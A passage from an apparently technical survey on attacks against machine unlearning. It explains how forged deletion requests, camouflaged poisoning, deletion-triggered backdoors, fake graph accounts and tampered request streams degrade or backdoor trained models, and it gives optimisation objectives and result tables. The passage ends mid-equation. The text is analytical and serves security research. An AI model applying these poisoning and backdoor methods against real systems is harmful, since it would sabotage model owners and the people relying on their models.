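An owner can keep forged images out by finding the stored training image most similar to each submitted one and unlearning that stored image instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) mainly used forged images in *Unlearn and Burn*, but they also tested what an attacker could still do against this safeguard. For each of four set sizes, they drew 3,000 random forget sets of valid CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. They then measured retain error, the percentage of retained images that the model misclassified after unlearning.

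| Images in the forget set | Lowest retain error | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Deleting at least one of the ten-image sets made the model fail on nearly a third of the data it was supposed to keep, even though all ten images were genuine. The researchers found this set without optimising anything. An attacker with a copy of the model could run the same trials privately and request deletion of only the most damaging set.

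The errors for larger sets are probably small because of averaging. At all four sizes, unlearning took a single step along the average gradient of the forget set. The average gradient of ten images can point in an unusual direction, but in a random hundred the effects of unusual images mostly cancel out. Large forget sets may still be unsafe, because a deliberate search might find a hundred harmful images, which a random draw is very unlikely to do.

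### When the owner retrains

Gradient ascent is one of the cruder methods, so Huang and colleagues also tried exact unlearning. They drew 500 random forget sets at each of four sizes, from 100 to 5,000 images. With 100 images deleted, the highest retain error was 12.8% and the mean was 11.2%. With 5,000 deleted, the highest was 13.9% and the mean was 11.4%. The researchers conclude that exact unlearning becomes slightly more vulnerable as the forget set grows. Some of the gap between the highest and mean errors is probably due to chance, since two retraining runs on identical data also differ.

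Cianfarani and Cohen selected the deletions on purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. For record $j$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ records, it is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z_j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{z_j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

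where $h(S)$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on the subset $S$. The value is the record's average contribution to accuracy over subsets of every size. Calculating it exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset, so the researchers estimated it with a simpler classifier that labels an image according to its ten nearest neighbours.

They then deleted the 9,000 most valuable images, 36% of the training set, and retrained. Test accuracy was 81.6%, only 1.6 percentage points lower than the 83.2% after 9,000 random deletions, even though the attacker knew the whole training set. Ranking images by how well the model already fitted them, or by how exposed they were to membership inference, also did about as much damage as random deletion.

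The attack did much more damage when Cianfarani and Cohen recalculated the ranking as the deletions went on, so that it reflected only the images still in the training set. Accuracy after retraining fell to 62.7% on average. An attacker who knows the whole training set could in principle work out an equally harmful set of deletions in advance and submit it all at once, because with full retraining the final model depends only on which records are gone. The researchers also suspect that their estimate of the Shapley value weakened the original attack, and they prove that even an exact one-off ranking is not always the best choice.

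The attack's effect also depends on how the owner removes the records from the model. Relabelling gave broadly similar results to retraining, but under SCRUB the one-off ranking did not appear to reduce accuracy, and recalculating it made much less difference. Relabelling and SCRUB both train the original model further, which the researchers believe is why its accuracy rose after the first thousand deletions.

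The small effect of the one-off ranking is consistent with the 2023 success rates because the attackers had different goals. Zhao and colleagues' attacker needs to change the model's answer on only one example, which may already be close to a boundary between classes. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to change the answers on many examples whose classes are still well represented in the remaining data. This takes many well-chosen deletions, but the fall to 62.7% shows that exact retraining does not prevent it. The SISA results suggest that exact unlearning doesn't reliably protect individuals either.

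### Deleting data that helped

The "Unlearning Usability Attack", from *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, does serious general damage with far fewer deletions. The attacker contributes useful training data and later asks the owner to unlearn it. Although the attacker planted these records, an owner who checks the requests would find them genuine, because the model did learn from the data and every copy submitted for deletion matches the original.

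The attacker makes the data by dataset condensation, which packs the information in many images into a few synthetic ones. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be real images that the attacker knows and $m_1, \dots, m_k$ the synthetic ones. The attacker adjusts the synthetic images to minimise

$$E_\theta \left\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\theta(x_i) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi_\theta(m_j) \right\|^2,$$

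where $\phi_\theta$ is a network that turns an image into a shorter list of features, and $E_\theta$ is the average over many versions of the network with different parameters. The synthetic images end up with nearly the same average features as the real ones.

On CIFAR-10 the attacker contributed ten condensed images per class, or 0.2% of the training data. The model's test accuracy was about 90% before any deletions. Afterwards it depended on what the owner had unlearned:

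| Unlearning method | Ordinary images | Condensed images, attacker knows 2% of the data | Condensed images, attacker knows all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 86.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 77.8% | 69.8% |
| First-order | 89.3% | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Second-order | 89.6% | 77.6% | 57.5% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. An attacker who knew just 2% of the training data could still lower the model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points under every method. The condensed images also worked when the attacker made them with a different network design from the owner's, and five tools for detecting poisoned data flagged none of them.

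An attacker who knows none of the training data can condense a related public dataset instead. The researchers used plain handwritten digits to attack a model trained on digits with photographic backgrounds. The model's accuracy was 74.9% after its owner unlearned the condensed digits by gradient ascent, compared with 98.5% after unlearning ordinary images. The attack was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of everyday objects. Accuracy there was 68.3% after unlearning condensed images and 74.3% after unlearning ordinary ones, although the attacker had contributed 1% of the data.

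The experiments favour the attacker in one respect, because the researchers tuned each unlearning method on ordinary images and then applied the same settings to the condensed ones. They also ruled out further training on retained data, citing privacy concerns about reusing people's data. An owner who allowed such training might recover some of the lost accuracy. Losses this large would be obvious to anyone who tested the model before putting it back into service.

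The damage comes from approximate unlearning methods that, in removing the influence of the condensed images, also remove much of what the model learned from everyone else's data. The paper attributes the damage to losing the knowledge packed into the condensed images, but this can't fully explain it, because the real images are still in the training set and contain the same knowledge. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model without any condensed images, its accuracy was 89.7%, about the same as with them. An owner who retrained after the deletions should therefore end up with a model about as good as the original.

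## One-shot attacks with forged or planted records

An attacker who can write a record's content has more control over how unlearning changes the model than one who can only choose among existing records. The attacker can forge a record after training and ask the owner to unlearn it, even though the model never learned from it, or plant a record in the training data and request its deletion later. Forging needs no preparation but works only if the owner's unlearning procedure uses the data submitted with the request. Planting takes more preparation, but some attacks with planted records work even when the owner retrains from scratch.

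### Unlearning what the model never learned

Definitions of unlearning assume that the forget set lies inside the training set. An owner who retrains from scratch doesn't need this assumption, because a forged record isn't in the training data, so there is nothing to leave out. The assumption matters when the owner uses the submitted data to calculate the updated model. Suppose again that the model is the mean of the numbers 1 to 10, and the owner has kept only their sum, 55, and their count. To delete a number, the owner subtracts it from the sum and divides by nine. A request to delete one of the ten numbers can lower the mean from 5.5 to no less than 5, but a forged request to delete the number 55 lowers it to zero.

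Gradient ascent has the same weakness. It raises the loss on whatever data the owner feeds in, whether or not the model has learned anything from them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, worked out what this does to the retained data. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_R$ the gradient of the loss on the retain set. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on the retain set by approximately

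$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_R \rangle.$$

The inner product is large and positive when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. In that case, raising the loss on the forget set also raises it on the retain set.

Kim and colleagues measured this on a language model that had memorised facts about invented authors. In one run, they used gradient ascent to unlearn some of these facts. In another, they added an equal number of unseen facts about the same authors. The unseen facts had a much larger inner product with the retain set than the memorised ones. After 60 steps, the average probability the model gave to correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658 in the first run and to 0.412 in the second. The extra facts hardly improved the intended forgetting, since the probability of the memorised answers fell to 0.312 without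 them and 0.292 with them. The wording of the model's answers about other authors suffered less than these probabilities suggest, as its overlap with the correct wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.640 in the first run and 0.609 in the second.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the gradients overlap. The gradient for a memorised fact mostly concerns that fact, so it overlaps little with the gradient for other authors. A fact the model never learned has no such specific target, and its gradient overlaps with much of what the model does know. The gradient's length probably matters too. With the usual classifier loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. This is 0.01 for a well-learned example with $p = 0.99$, but 0.9 for an unfamiliar one with $p = 0.1$.

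No one in this experiment was attacking the model. People who ask for deletion usually can't know what a model has memorised, so their requests may include data it never learned. An attacker can do more damage by designing the data to maximise the inner product.

### Forging images

Huang and colleagues did this with images. Their attacker starts with a few genuine training images and alters the pixels, keeping the labels, to maximise

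$$g(X) = L_{\text{retain}}\big(R(\theta^*, X)\big),$$

the loss on the retain set after the owner has unlearned the images $X$. The attacker repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises $g$. Finding this direction means differentiating through the unlearning step, which itself contains a gradient. For a single step of gradient ascent with loss $\ell$ on the submitted images, the chain rule gives

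$$\nabla_X\, g = \eta \left[ \frac{\partial}{\partial X} \nabla_\theta \ell(X; \theta^*) \right]^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^u).$$

The bracketed matrix describes how each pixel affects the unlearning gradient, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that most harms performance on the retained data. Standard software can compute the product without writing out the enormous matrix. On CIFAR-10, a thousand steps of this search took about 72 seconds on one graphics processor.

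This version is white-box. In the query-only version, the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or design but can find out the value of $g$ for any set of images. The attacker adds a small random pattern $\Delta$ to the images, subtracts the same pattern, and uses the difference between the two results to estimate the gradient:

$$\nabla g(X) \approx \frac{g(X + \Delta) - g(X - \Delta)}{2}\, \Delta.$$

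The researchers tested both versions on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet. For each number of images, they attacked five random starting sets and kept the best attack settings for each. These are the average falls in accuracy on the retain set, in percentage points, compared with unlearning the unaltered images:

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, query-only | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, query-only |
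|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

The white-box attack cut test accuracy to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, even though the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The query-only attack got weaker as the deletion request included more images, probably because each extra CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 pixel values to search over. The paper's abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the query-only attack on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show accuracy falling by at most 38 points from about 87%.

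An attacker can also target one class. With 100 forged images, accuracy fell by 54.5 to 92.3 points on the chosen CIFAR-10 class, depending on the class, and by less than 10 points on the others. Smaller requests were less reliable, and with 20 images, accuracy on cars fell by only 17.1 points.

The second, "query-only" version is harder to carry out than its name suggests. Each query returns the loss on retained data after a trial run of unlearning. Each step of the search needs at least two queries, and Huang and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 steps. An owner is unlikely to run thousands of trial deletions for a stranger and report the results. A more realistic attacker would design the images on a substitute model. When Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained data fell by an average of 48.4 points with 10 images but only 3.6 points with 100.

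The attacker can start without genuine training images. The query-only search lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 67.1 points when it started from ten images of random pixels, and by 30.7 points with ten images from another dataset. An owner who compared these requests with stored training data would probably notice them, but small alterations to real training images are harder to catch.

All of these tests used gradient ascent or close variants. Two of the variants include a retain term, either the loss on retained examples or the penalty for drift. The attack still lowered retain accuracy by 89 to 97 points in the worst of the five cases for each size. However, these terms could do little in this experiment, because the owner took only one unlearning step with forget sets this small. That step starts from the original model, where there is no drift and the gradient of the drift penalty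 is therefore zero. The gradient of the loss on retained examples is also likely to be small, because the model already fits them well. Taking many small steps might give the owner more protection.

### Why small changes can be enough

Huang and colleagues also prove that a similar attack exists for a simple linear model. Each of the $n$ training records is a vector $x_i$ of length about 1, with a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The learner multiplies each record by its label and adds up the results to get $\hat h = \sum_i y_i x_i$, then classifies a record $x$ by the sign of $\langle \hat h, x \rangle$. To unlearn a record $x$ with label $y$, the owner subtracts $y x$ from $\hat h$. For honest requests, this gives exactly the model that retraining would produce.

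The attacker takes $m$ genuine records and moves each of them a short distance $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, y\, \frac{\hat h}{\|\hat h\|}.$$

When the owner subtracts the altered records, the result is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i \in \text{retain}} y_i x_i \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon m}{\|\hat h\|}\, \hat h.$$

The sum is the correct retrained model, and the last term comes from the alterations. Each alteration is small, but they all push the model in the same direction. Once $m$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, the last term outweighs the sum and the model misclassifies every retained record. With 10,000 training records and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that takes a little over 200 altered records.

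The proof requires far more features than records, and it doesn't explain why ten images are enough to ruin a neural network. The researchers suspect that small pixel changes can cause larger changes in a network's gradients. But the proof shows that an unlearning method can be exact for every honest request and still fail completely when the requester changes the data.

### Camouflaged poisoning

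If the owner unlearns only from its own stored records, the attacker has to get harmful records into storage before training. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this called camouflaged poisoning. The attacker contributes harmful records together with camouflage records that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the camouflage records, and the harmful records take effect.

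In the ten-number example, where the model approves an application if the mean exceeds 5, the attacker plants two zeros as the harmful records and two 11s as camouflage. The mean of all fourteen numbers is still 5.5, so an owner who tests the model sees nothing wrong. The attacker then requests deletion of the two 11s. The mean of the remaining twelve falls to about 4.6, and the model rejects the application.

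Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack. The owner first trains $A(D_c \cup P \cup C)$, where $D_c$ is everyone else's data, $P$ is the harmful records and $C$ is the camouflage. This model behaves much like $A(D_c)$. When $C$ is deleted, an exact procedure must produce $A(D_c \cup P)$, which is an ordinary poisoned model, so carrying out the request more faithfully makes the attack more likely to succeed.

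*Hidden Poison* describes attacks that use harmful records with correct labels to make an image classifier mislabel one particular test image. The experiments covered CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues later repeated the attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2025). The attack never succeeded before the deletion, but afterwards it succeeded between 80% and 88% of the time under four approximate unlearning methods and 85% of the time under SISA.

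### Backdoors that appear after deletion

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph, and then gives the label the attacker chose. *ReVeil* (2025) applies camouflage to backdoors. The attacker plants some records that carry the trigger and others that hide its effect, then has the second group deleted. The attacker can make both groups without access to the owner's model.

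Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, tried to create a backdoor without planting anything harmful. Their attacker has contributed genuine records and chooses some of them for deletion, using nearly the same relaxed variables as Zhao and colleagues. The difference is that the attacker also designs the trigger, $\tau$. The search minimises

$$\alpha \sum_k L\big(f^u(x_k), y_k\big) + \beta \sum_k L\big(f^u(x_k + \tau), y_t\big) + \gamma \sum_j \omega_j,$$

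where $f^u$ is the unlearned model, $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants and $\omega_j$ is 1 if the attacker requests deletion of record $j$. The three terms keep the model accurate on ordinary images, make it give the chosen label when the trigger is present, and limit the number of deletions. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and improving the choice of records.

In a second version, the attacker picks a trigger in advance and plants it in a few correctly labelled images. The attacker then deletes other records of their own to strengthen the trigger's effect. The table gives results for both versions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning. "Success" is the share of images from other classes that receive the attacker's label when they carry the trigger.

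| Share of training data the attacker contributed | Nothing planted: success | Nothing planted: accuracy | Trigger in 1% of data: success | Trigger in 1% of data: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 58.4% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 73.9% | 81.2% |
| 50% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 86.3% | 79.4% |

Accuracy was about 91% before the deletions. The attacker deleted between 1.6% and 4.1% of the training set, and the most successful attacks lowered accuracy by more than ten points, a drop an owner would probably notice.

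The planted trigger already worked 37.4% of the time before the deletions, and the deletions raised that rate. Deleting the same number of the attacker's records at random left it at 31.2% or lower, so the increase depended on which records were deleted.

The evidence for the version without planting is weaker. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with random deletions and a random trigger, which succeeded about 2% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the deletions from that of the trigger. Some small patterns can fool an unchanged model on many images, so a carefully designed trigger might have worked fairly well without any deletions. Testing the same trigger on the original model would have shown whether it did.

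The researchers also tested what happens when other people's requests arrive in the same batch, a question that Jasiorski and colleagues had raised. Without planting, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time when 60% of the deleted records came from ordinary users. Attackers who could only query the model did less well, with success rates without planting of 22.3% to 64.8%, depending on how closely their substitute model resembled the owner's. With a planted trigger, their success rates ranged from 49.1% to 77.3%.

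### Choosing the target later

With camouflage, the attacker must choose a target before training. Zhou and colleagues designed the Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack (DDPA) to remove this restriction. The attacker plants several groups of records, and deleting each group shifts the model's parameters in a different direction. After training, the attacker picks a target, works out which parameter values would produce the desired mistake, and requests deletion of the groups that together move the model toward those values.

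This works only if the attacker can predict the effect of each deletion, which is difficult when the loss has many dips and bends. DDPA therefore builds its groups around points where the loss is nearly convex. For each candidate point $x$, let $L_x(w)$ be the loss as a function of the parameters $w$, and let $L'_x(w)$ be a convex approximation of it. The attacker looks for a set of points $G$ that minimises

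$$\sum_{x \in G} \max_{w} \big| L_x(w) - L'_x(w) \big|.$$

The attacker also spaces the groups evenly, so that their directions form a regular simplex (an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron generalized to any number of dimensions). This keeps several groups from all pushing the same way.

When every attacker knew the target in advance, DDPA had only a small advantage. On CIFAR-100 with first-order unlearning and 5% of the data deleted, it succeeded 92.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% to 89.0% for nine earlier attacks. Its success rate before deletion was zero. DDPA's flexibility mattered more when the earlier attacks had to prepare for 5, 10 or 20 possible target classes. The weakest of them then succeeded as little as 5.9% of the time, while DDPA reached 88.3%. In the first test, DDPA's success rate fell to 81.3% without the nearly convex points and to 80.0% without the simplex.

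The claim that DDPA can reach any target needs some caution, because a simplex with $n$ corners spans only $n - 1$ dimensions and a neural network can have millions of parameters. In the experiments, the available directions were enough to make the model mislabel images from the datasets tested, but the geometry doesn't guarantee this for every target. DDPA also reached 89.7% under SISA, so retraining the affected shards did not stop it. The attacker deletes only some of the planted records, and the rest can still influence the retrained model.

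### Fake accounts in a graph

In *Attack by Unlearning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) attacked graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things such as the users of a social network. The model labels each node, such as a user, from its own features and those of its neighbours. Forged requests are poorly suited to this setting because a user can only ask the model's owner to delete an account that exists. The attacker instead creates fake accounts before training and deletes them all afterwards.

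The researchers set the attacker three goals. The model should become much less accurate once the owner unlearns the fake accounts, it should work normally until then, and it should keep working if the owner unlearns only other people's accounts. The attacker knows the training graph but can't see or query the model, so they train a substitute and treat its predictions $\hat y_v$ as the correct labels. They then choose the fake accounts' features and connections to maximise

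$$\sum_{v} L\big(f_v(\theta^u_{\text{fake}}), \hat y_v\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{v} L\big(f_v(\theta^u_{\text{other}}), \hat y_v\big).$$

Here $f_v$ is the substitute's prediction for node $v$. The parameters $\theta^u_{\text{fake}}$ result from unlearning the fake accounts, and $\theta^u_{\text{other}}$ from unlearning some genuine ones. The first term rewards damage after the attacker's request, and the second penalises damage after anyone else's. Limiting the number of connections per account helps the fake accounts look normal.

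To make the search manageable, the attacker approximates unlearning with a single gradient step. A connection either exists or doesn't, but during the search the attacker gives each possible connection a value between 0 and 1, because rounding at every step would erase small improvements before they add up. At the end, the attacker keeps only the few connections with the highest values.

In the main experiments, the number of fake accounts was 5% of the number of original nodes, and each fake account had five connections. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, before and after the owner unlearned the fake accounts. GIF and CEU are graph versions of the second-order update.

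| Dataset | GIF | CEU | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% → 61.0% | 79.0% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 47.9% |
| Citeseer | 73.8% → 20.7% | 72.7% → 22.8% | 73.5% → 41.4% |
| Pubmed | 83.5% → 24.4% | 81.0% → 21.5% | 82.8% → 68.0% |
| Flickr | 43.2% → 28.6% | 43.2% → 28.6% | 43.2% → 30.1% |

The attack also mostly met the second goal. Before any deletion, the fake accounts changed accuracy by no more than about four percentage points. The penalty in the attacker's objective helped with the third goal. On Citeseer, accuracy after unlearning a random genuine node was 72.9% with the penalty and 65.2% without it.

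Some of the damage did not depend on optimising the fake accounts. On Cora with gradient ascent, deleting fake accounts with random features lowered accuracy by 31.3 points, nearly as much as the 34.7 points from deleting optimised ones. On Pubmed with CEU, deleting random accounts lowered accuracy by 41.0 points. In these cases the unlearning method was itself fragile. The evidence that optimisation matters is much stronger with GIF, where deleting random accounts never lowered accuracy by more than five points and deleting optimised ones lowered it by between 15 and 59.

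Retraining from scratch would prevent this attack's damage, because removing all the fake accounts leaves the same training data as if the attacker had never joined. The damage occurs only because approximate unlearning fails to reproduce the model that retraining would give.

### Making deletion slow

The records that Marchant and colleagues planted slow deletion down by pushing up the error bound, $b$, that decides when the owner must retrain. The certified method they attacked is for linear models, and it adds random noise during training to hide the small errors in its quick updates. For each deletion it adds

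$$\gamma\, \|X\|\, \|\Delta\theta\|\, \|X \Delta\theta\|$$

to $b$, where $X$ contains the features of the remaining data, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. When $b$ exceeds

$$\frac{\sigma \epsilon}{\sqrt{2 \log (3 / 2\delta)}},$$

the noise can no longer hide the error and the owner must retrain. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are the limits in the definition of $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning.

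The attacker doesn't need to see other people's data. When the attacker used similar data instead, the model trained on the handwritten 3s and 8s still needed full retraining after about 8 deletions. The attack also reduced the number of deletions between retrainings by 67% to 79% on three other datasets.

The owner can resist the attack by making the model less sensitive to individual records, but this lowers accuracy. When the researchers made the penalty on large parameters ten times stronger, the number of deletions before retraining under attack rose from about 8 to 512, while accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.0%. Some simple models, such as linear regression and naive Bayes, avoid the problem because their exact updates take the same time whatever the data contain.

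### What the attacker needs before training

| Attack | Preparation before training | Knowledge the attacker uses | Does full retraining prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged images (Huang and colleagues) | None | The unlearning method, and the model or a substitute | Yes |
| Camouflaged poisoning | Plant harmful records and camouflage | The model (*Hidden Poison*), or no access to it (*ReVeil*) | No |
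| Backdoor by deletion (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | Contribute 10% to 50% of the data, with or without a trigger | The model, or its answers to queries | Unclear |
| DDPA | Plant several groups of records | The model's design and parameters | Probably not |
| Fake accounts (Zhang and colleagues) | Create accounts equal to about 5% of the nodes | The training graph | Yes |
| Slow deletion (Marchant and colleagues) | Plant slightly altered records | The model's design, and the training data or similar data | No, retraining is the harm |

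Forging is the easiest attack to start, but an owner who keeps the training data can block it by unlearning the stored copies instead of the submitted ones. Forged requests are more dangerous when the owner has discarded the data, or when people describe what they want removed rather than pointing to a record.

Planting records is realistic wherever a model learns from public contributions, since anyone can upload a photograph or open an account. The main obstacle is the number of records needed. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and 5% of a social network with a million users is 50,000 fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can collect large parts of many graphs through public interfaces and that creating accounts is a normal user action. This makes a small attack plausible, but opening tens of thousands of accounts could attract attention.

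The attack also depends on the owner's decisions. The planted records must survive any filtering and enter the training set, and the owner must later agree to remove them from the model. Camouflage adds risk because the harmful records and the camouflage must both survive. If the owner's filter removes only the camouflage, the model is faulty from the start and the owner may find the problem before release. A targeted attack like the one in *Hidden Poison* may still be the most practical of these attacks for a small group, since it needs only a few planted records and aims at a single test image, which an ordinary accuracy check is unlikely to cover.

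## Sequential attacks as a control problem

In the second half of Zhao and colleagues' 2023 paper, people ask a model's owner to add, delete or change records, and an attacker alters some of these requests before the owner carries them out. The attacker contributes no records and makes no requests of their own. Each alteration shifts the model slightly, and the attacker wants the shifts to add up to a model of their choosing. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a control problem, in which someone steers a changing system by acting on it repeatedly without knowing exactly what will happen next.

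### Tampering with a stream of requests

Each request $u_t = (o_t, z_t, z'_t)$ again consists of an instruction, an existing record and a new record. The owner carries out each request before handling the next, changing the model from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. Earlier work on such streams focused on additions and deletions, but Zhao and colleagues also include modifications because some unlearning methods let people remove part of a record, such as one answer in a survey.

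The attacker may change a record's contents only by an amount $a_t$ too small for anyone to notice. What the attacker does with it depends on the request:

| What the user asks for | What the owner receives after tampering |
|---|---|
| Add $z'_t$ | Add $z'_t + a_t$ |
| Replace $z_t$ with $z'_t$ | Replace $z_t$ with $z'_t + a_t$ |
| Delete $z_t$ | Replace $z_t$ with $z_t + a_t$ |

A deletion request contains no new record for the attacker to alter, so the attacker changes the "Delete" to a "Modify" and supplies a slightly changed copy of the record the user wanted removed. The record stays in the training data almost unchanged.

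The attacker cannot alter a request once the owner has carried it out. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for an attacker who tampers with a stream of inputs, such as the readings that a self-driving car's sensors send to its controls. The paper links this difficulty to the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. One good strategy is to let the first part of the stream pass, remember the best items in it, and then pick later items that match them.

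That strategy suits Mladenovic and colleagues' attacker because the model never changes, so attacking one input does not affect the value of attacking another. But in an unlearning system, each request changes the model. An alteration that helps now may be useless or harmful a few requests later, so the attacker has to plan ahead.

### The decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system, chooses an action and incurs a cost, and the system moves to a new state, partly at random. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost.

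Zhao and colleagues define the parts as follows:

- The *state* is $s_t = (\theta_t, u_t)$, the model's current parameters and the request that has just arrived.
- The *action* consists of a switch $k_t$, which is 1 if the attacker alters the request and 0 if not, and the small change $a_t$.
- The *transition* to the next state combines the owner's update, which they assume involves no randomness, with a new request drawn from a fixed probability distribution $P$.
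- The *cost* is the distance $d(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_{\text{tar}})$ between the updated model and the attacker's target model, which comes from a static attack worked out in advance.

The attacker also pays a charge of 1 for every altered request, because frequent tampering is more likely to arouse suspicion. The full problem is to find the policy $\Phi$ and the switches that achieve

$$\min_{\Phi,\, k} \; E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, d(\theta_{t+1}, \theta_{\text{tar}})\right] + \sum_t k_t.$$

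The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later distances count for less.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also uses the on/off switch, in attacks on software agents that play video games or drive simulated cars. It sets a fixed limit on the number of attacked steps instead of penalizing each one. By choosing when to attack, Sun and colleagues needed only one step in a driving simulator and two in the games Pong and Breakout, while an earlier method had attacked a quarter of all steps.

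### An example with ten numbers

Suppose again that the model is the mean of the numbers 1 to 10, which is 5.5, and that the attacker wants it to be 5.0. A user asks the owner to delete the 3. Deleting it raises the mean to $52/9 \approx 5.78$. If the attacker instead alters the request to "change 3 to 2", the mean falls to $54/10 = 5.4$.

If the attacker's penalty at each step is the squared distance, it is 0.605 after the honest deletion and 0.160 after the altered one, a reduction of about 0.445. Ignoring the discount, a reduction of that size must last three steps to offset the charge of 1. With plain distance, the reduction is 0.378 per step and must also last three steps.

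Whether the saving lasts depends on what other people request next. The table follows the two versions of the model through two more honest deletions, with two possibilities for the last one:

| Request | Mean if the attacker does nothing | Mean if the attacker alters the first request | Saving at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 3 | 5.78 | 5.40 | 0.445 |
| Then delete 8 | 5.50 | 5.11 | 0.238 |
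| Then delete 1 | 6.14 | 5.63 | 0.915 |
| Or, instead of 1, delete 9 | 5.00 | 4.63 | −0.141 |

If the third user deletes the 1, the attacker saves 1.60 over the three steps and comes out ahead. If that user deletes the 9, the untouched model reaches 5.0 by chance, so the attacker saves only 0.54 and would have done better to wait. At the first request, the attacker can only estimate how likely each of these deletions is.

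Most of the initial saving comes from blocking the deletion. If the attacker had replaced the 3 with an identical 3, the mean would have stayed at 5.5, and the saving would have been 0.355 of the 0.445. When the attacker can make only tiny changes, altering a deletion request may do little more than block it. Such tampering exploits the owner's failure to unlearn a record more than the unlearning itself.

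### Problems with the formulation

Zhao and colleagues apply the discount factor $\gamma$ to the distances but not to the charge. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and an alteration lowers the distance by 0.445 at every later step, forever. It reduces the discounted total by about 44.5 if made at the start, but by less than 1 if made after about 380 steps. The later alteration is not worth the charge, even though it has the same effect on the model. The attacker's best choice therefore depends on how long the attack has been running, but the policy that Zhao and colleagues train receives only the current model and request.

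The state also leaves out the training data. In the example, knowing that the mean is 5.5 and that someone wants to delete a 3 isn't enough to work out the next mean. It will be 5.78 if there are ten records but 5.53 if there are a hundred. This omission matters for second-order unlearning, because the Hessian depends on everyone's data, but not for first-order unlearning, where the update depends only on the current parameters and the records in the request.

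A fixed distribution of requests is also a simplification, since nobody can delete the same record twice. With 300 requests and thousands of records, the error is probably small. A more serious problem is that real requests may come in waves, for instance after a news story about a data leak. An attacker who had studied only quiet periods would then plan for the wrong pattern of requests.

### Learning when to attack

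With 300 requests, there are $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) ways to choose which ones to alter, not counting the choice of what changes to make. Zhao and colleagues avoid searching through these by training a neural network to act as the policy. The network takes the current state and returns a probability $p_t$ and a proposed change. The attacker alters the request if $p_t$ is at least 0.5 and otherwise lets it through.

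They train the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for problems in which actions can vary continuously, as a small change to a record can. DDPG trains two networks together. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy afterwards. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate closer to

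$$\text{cost just paid} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, \Phi(s_{t+1})),$$

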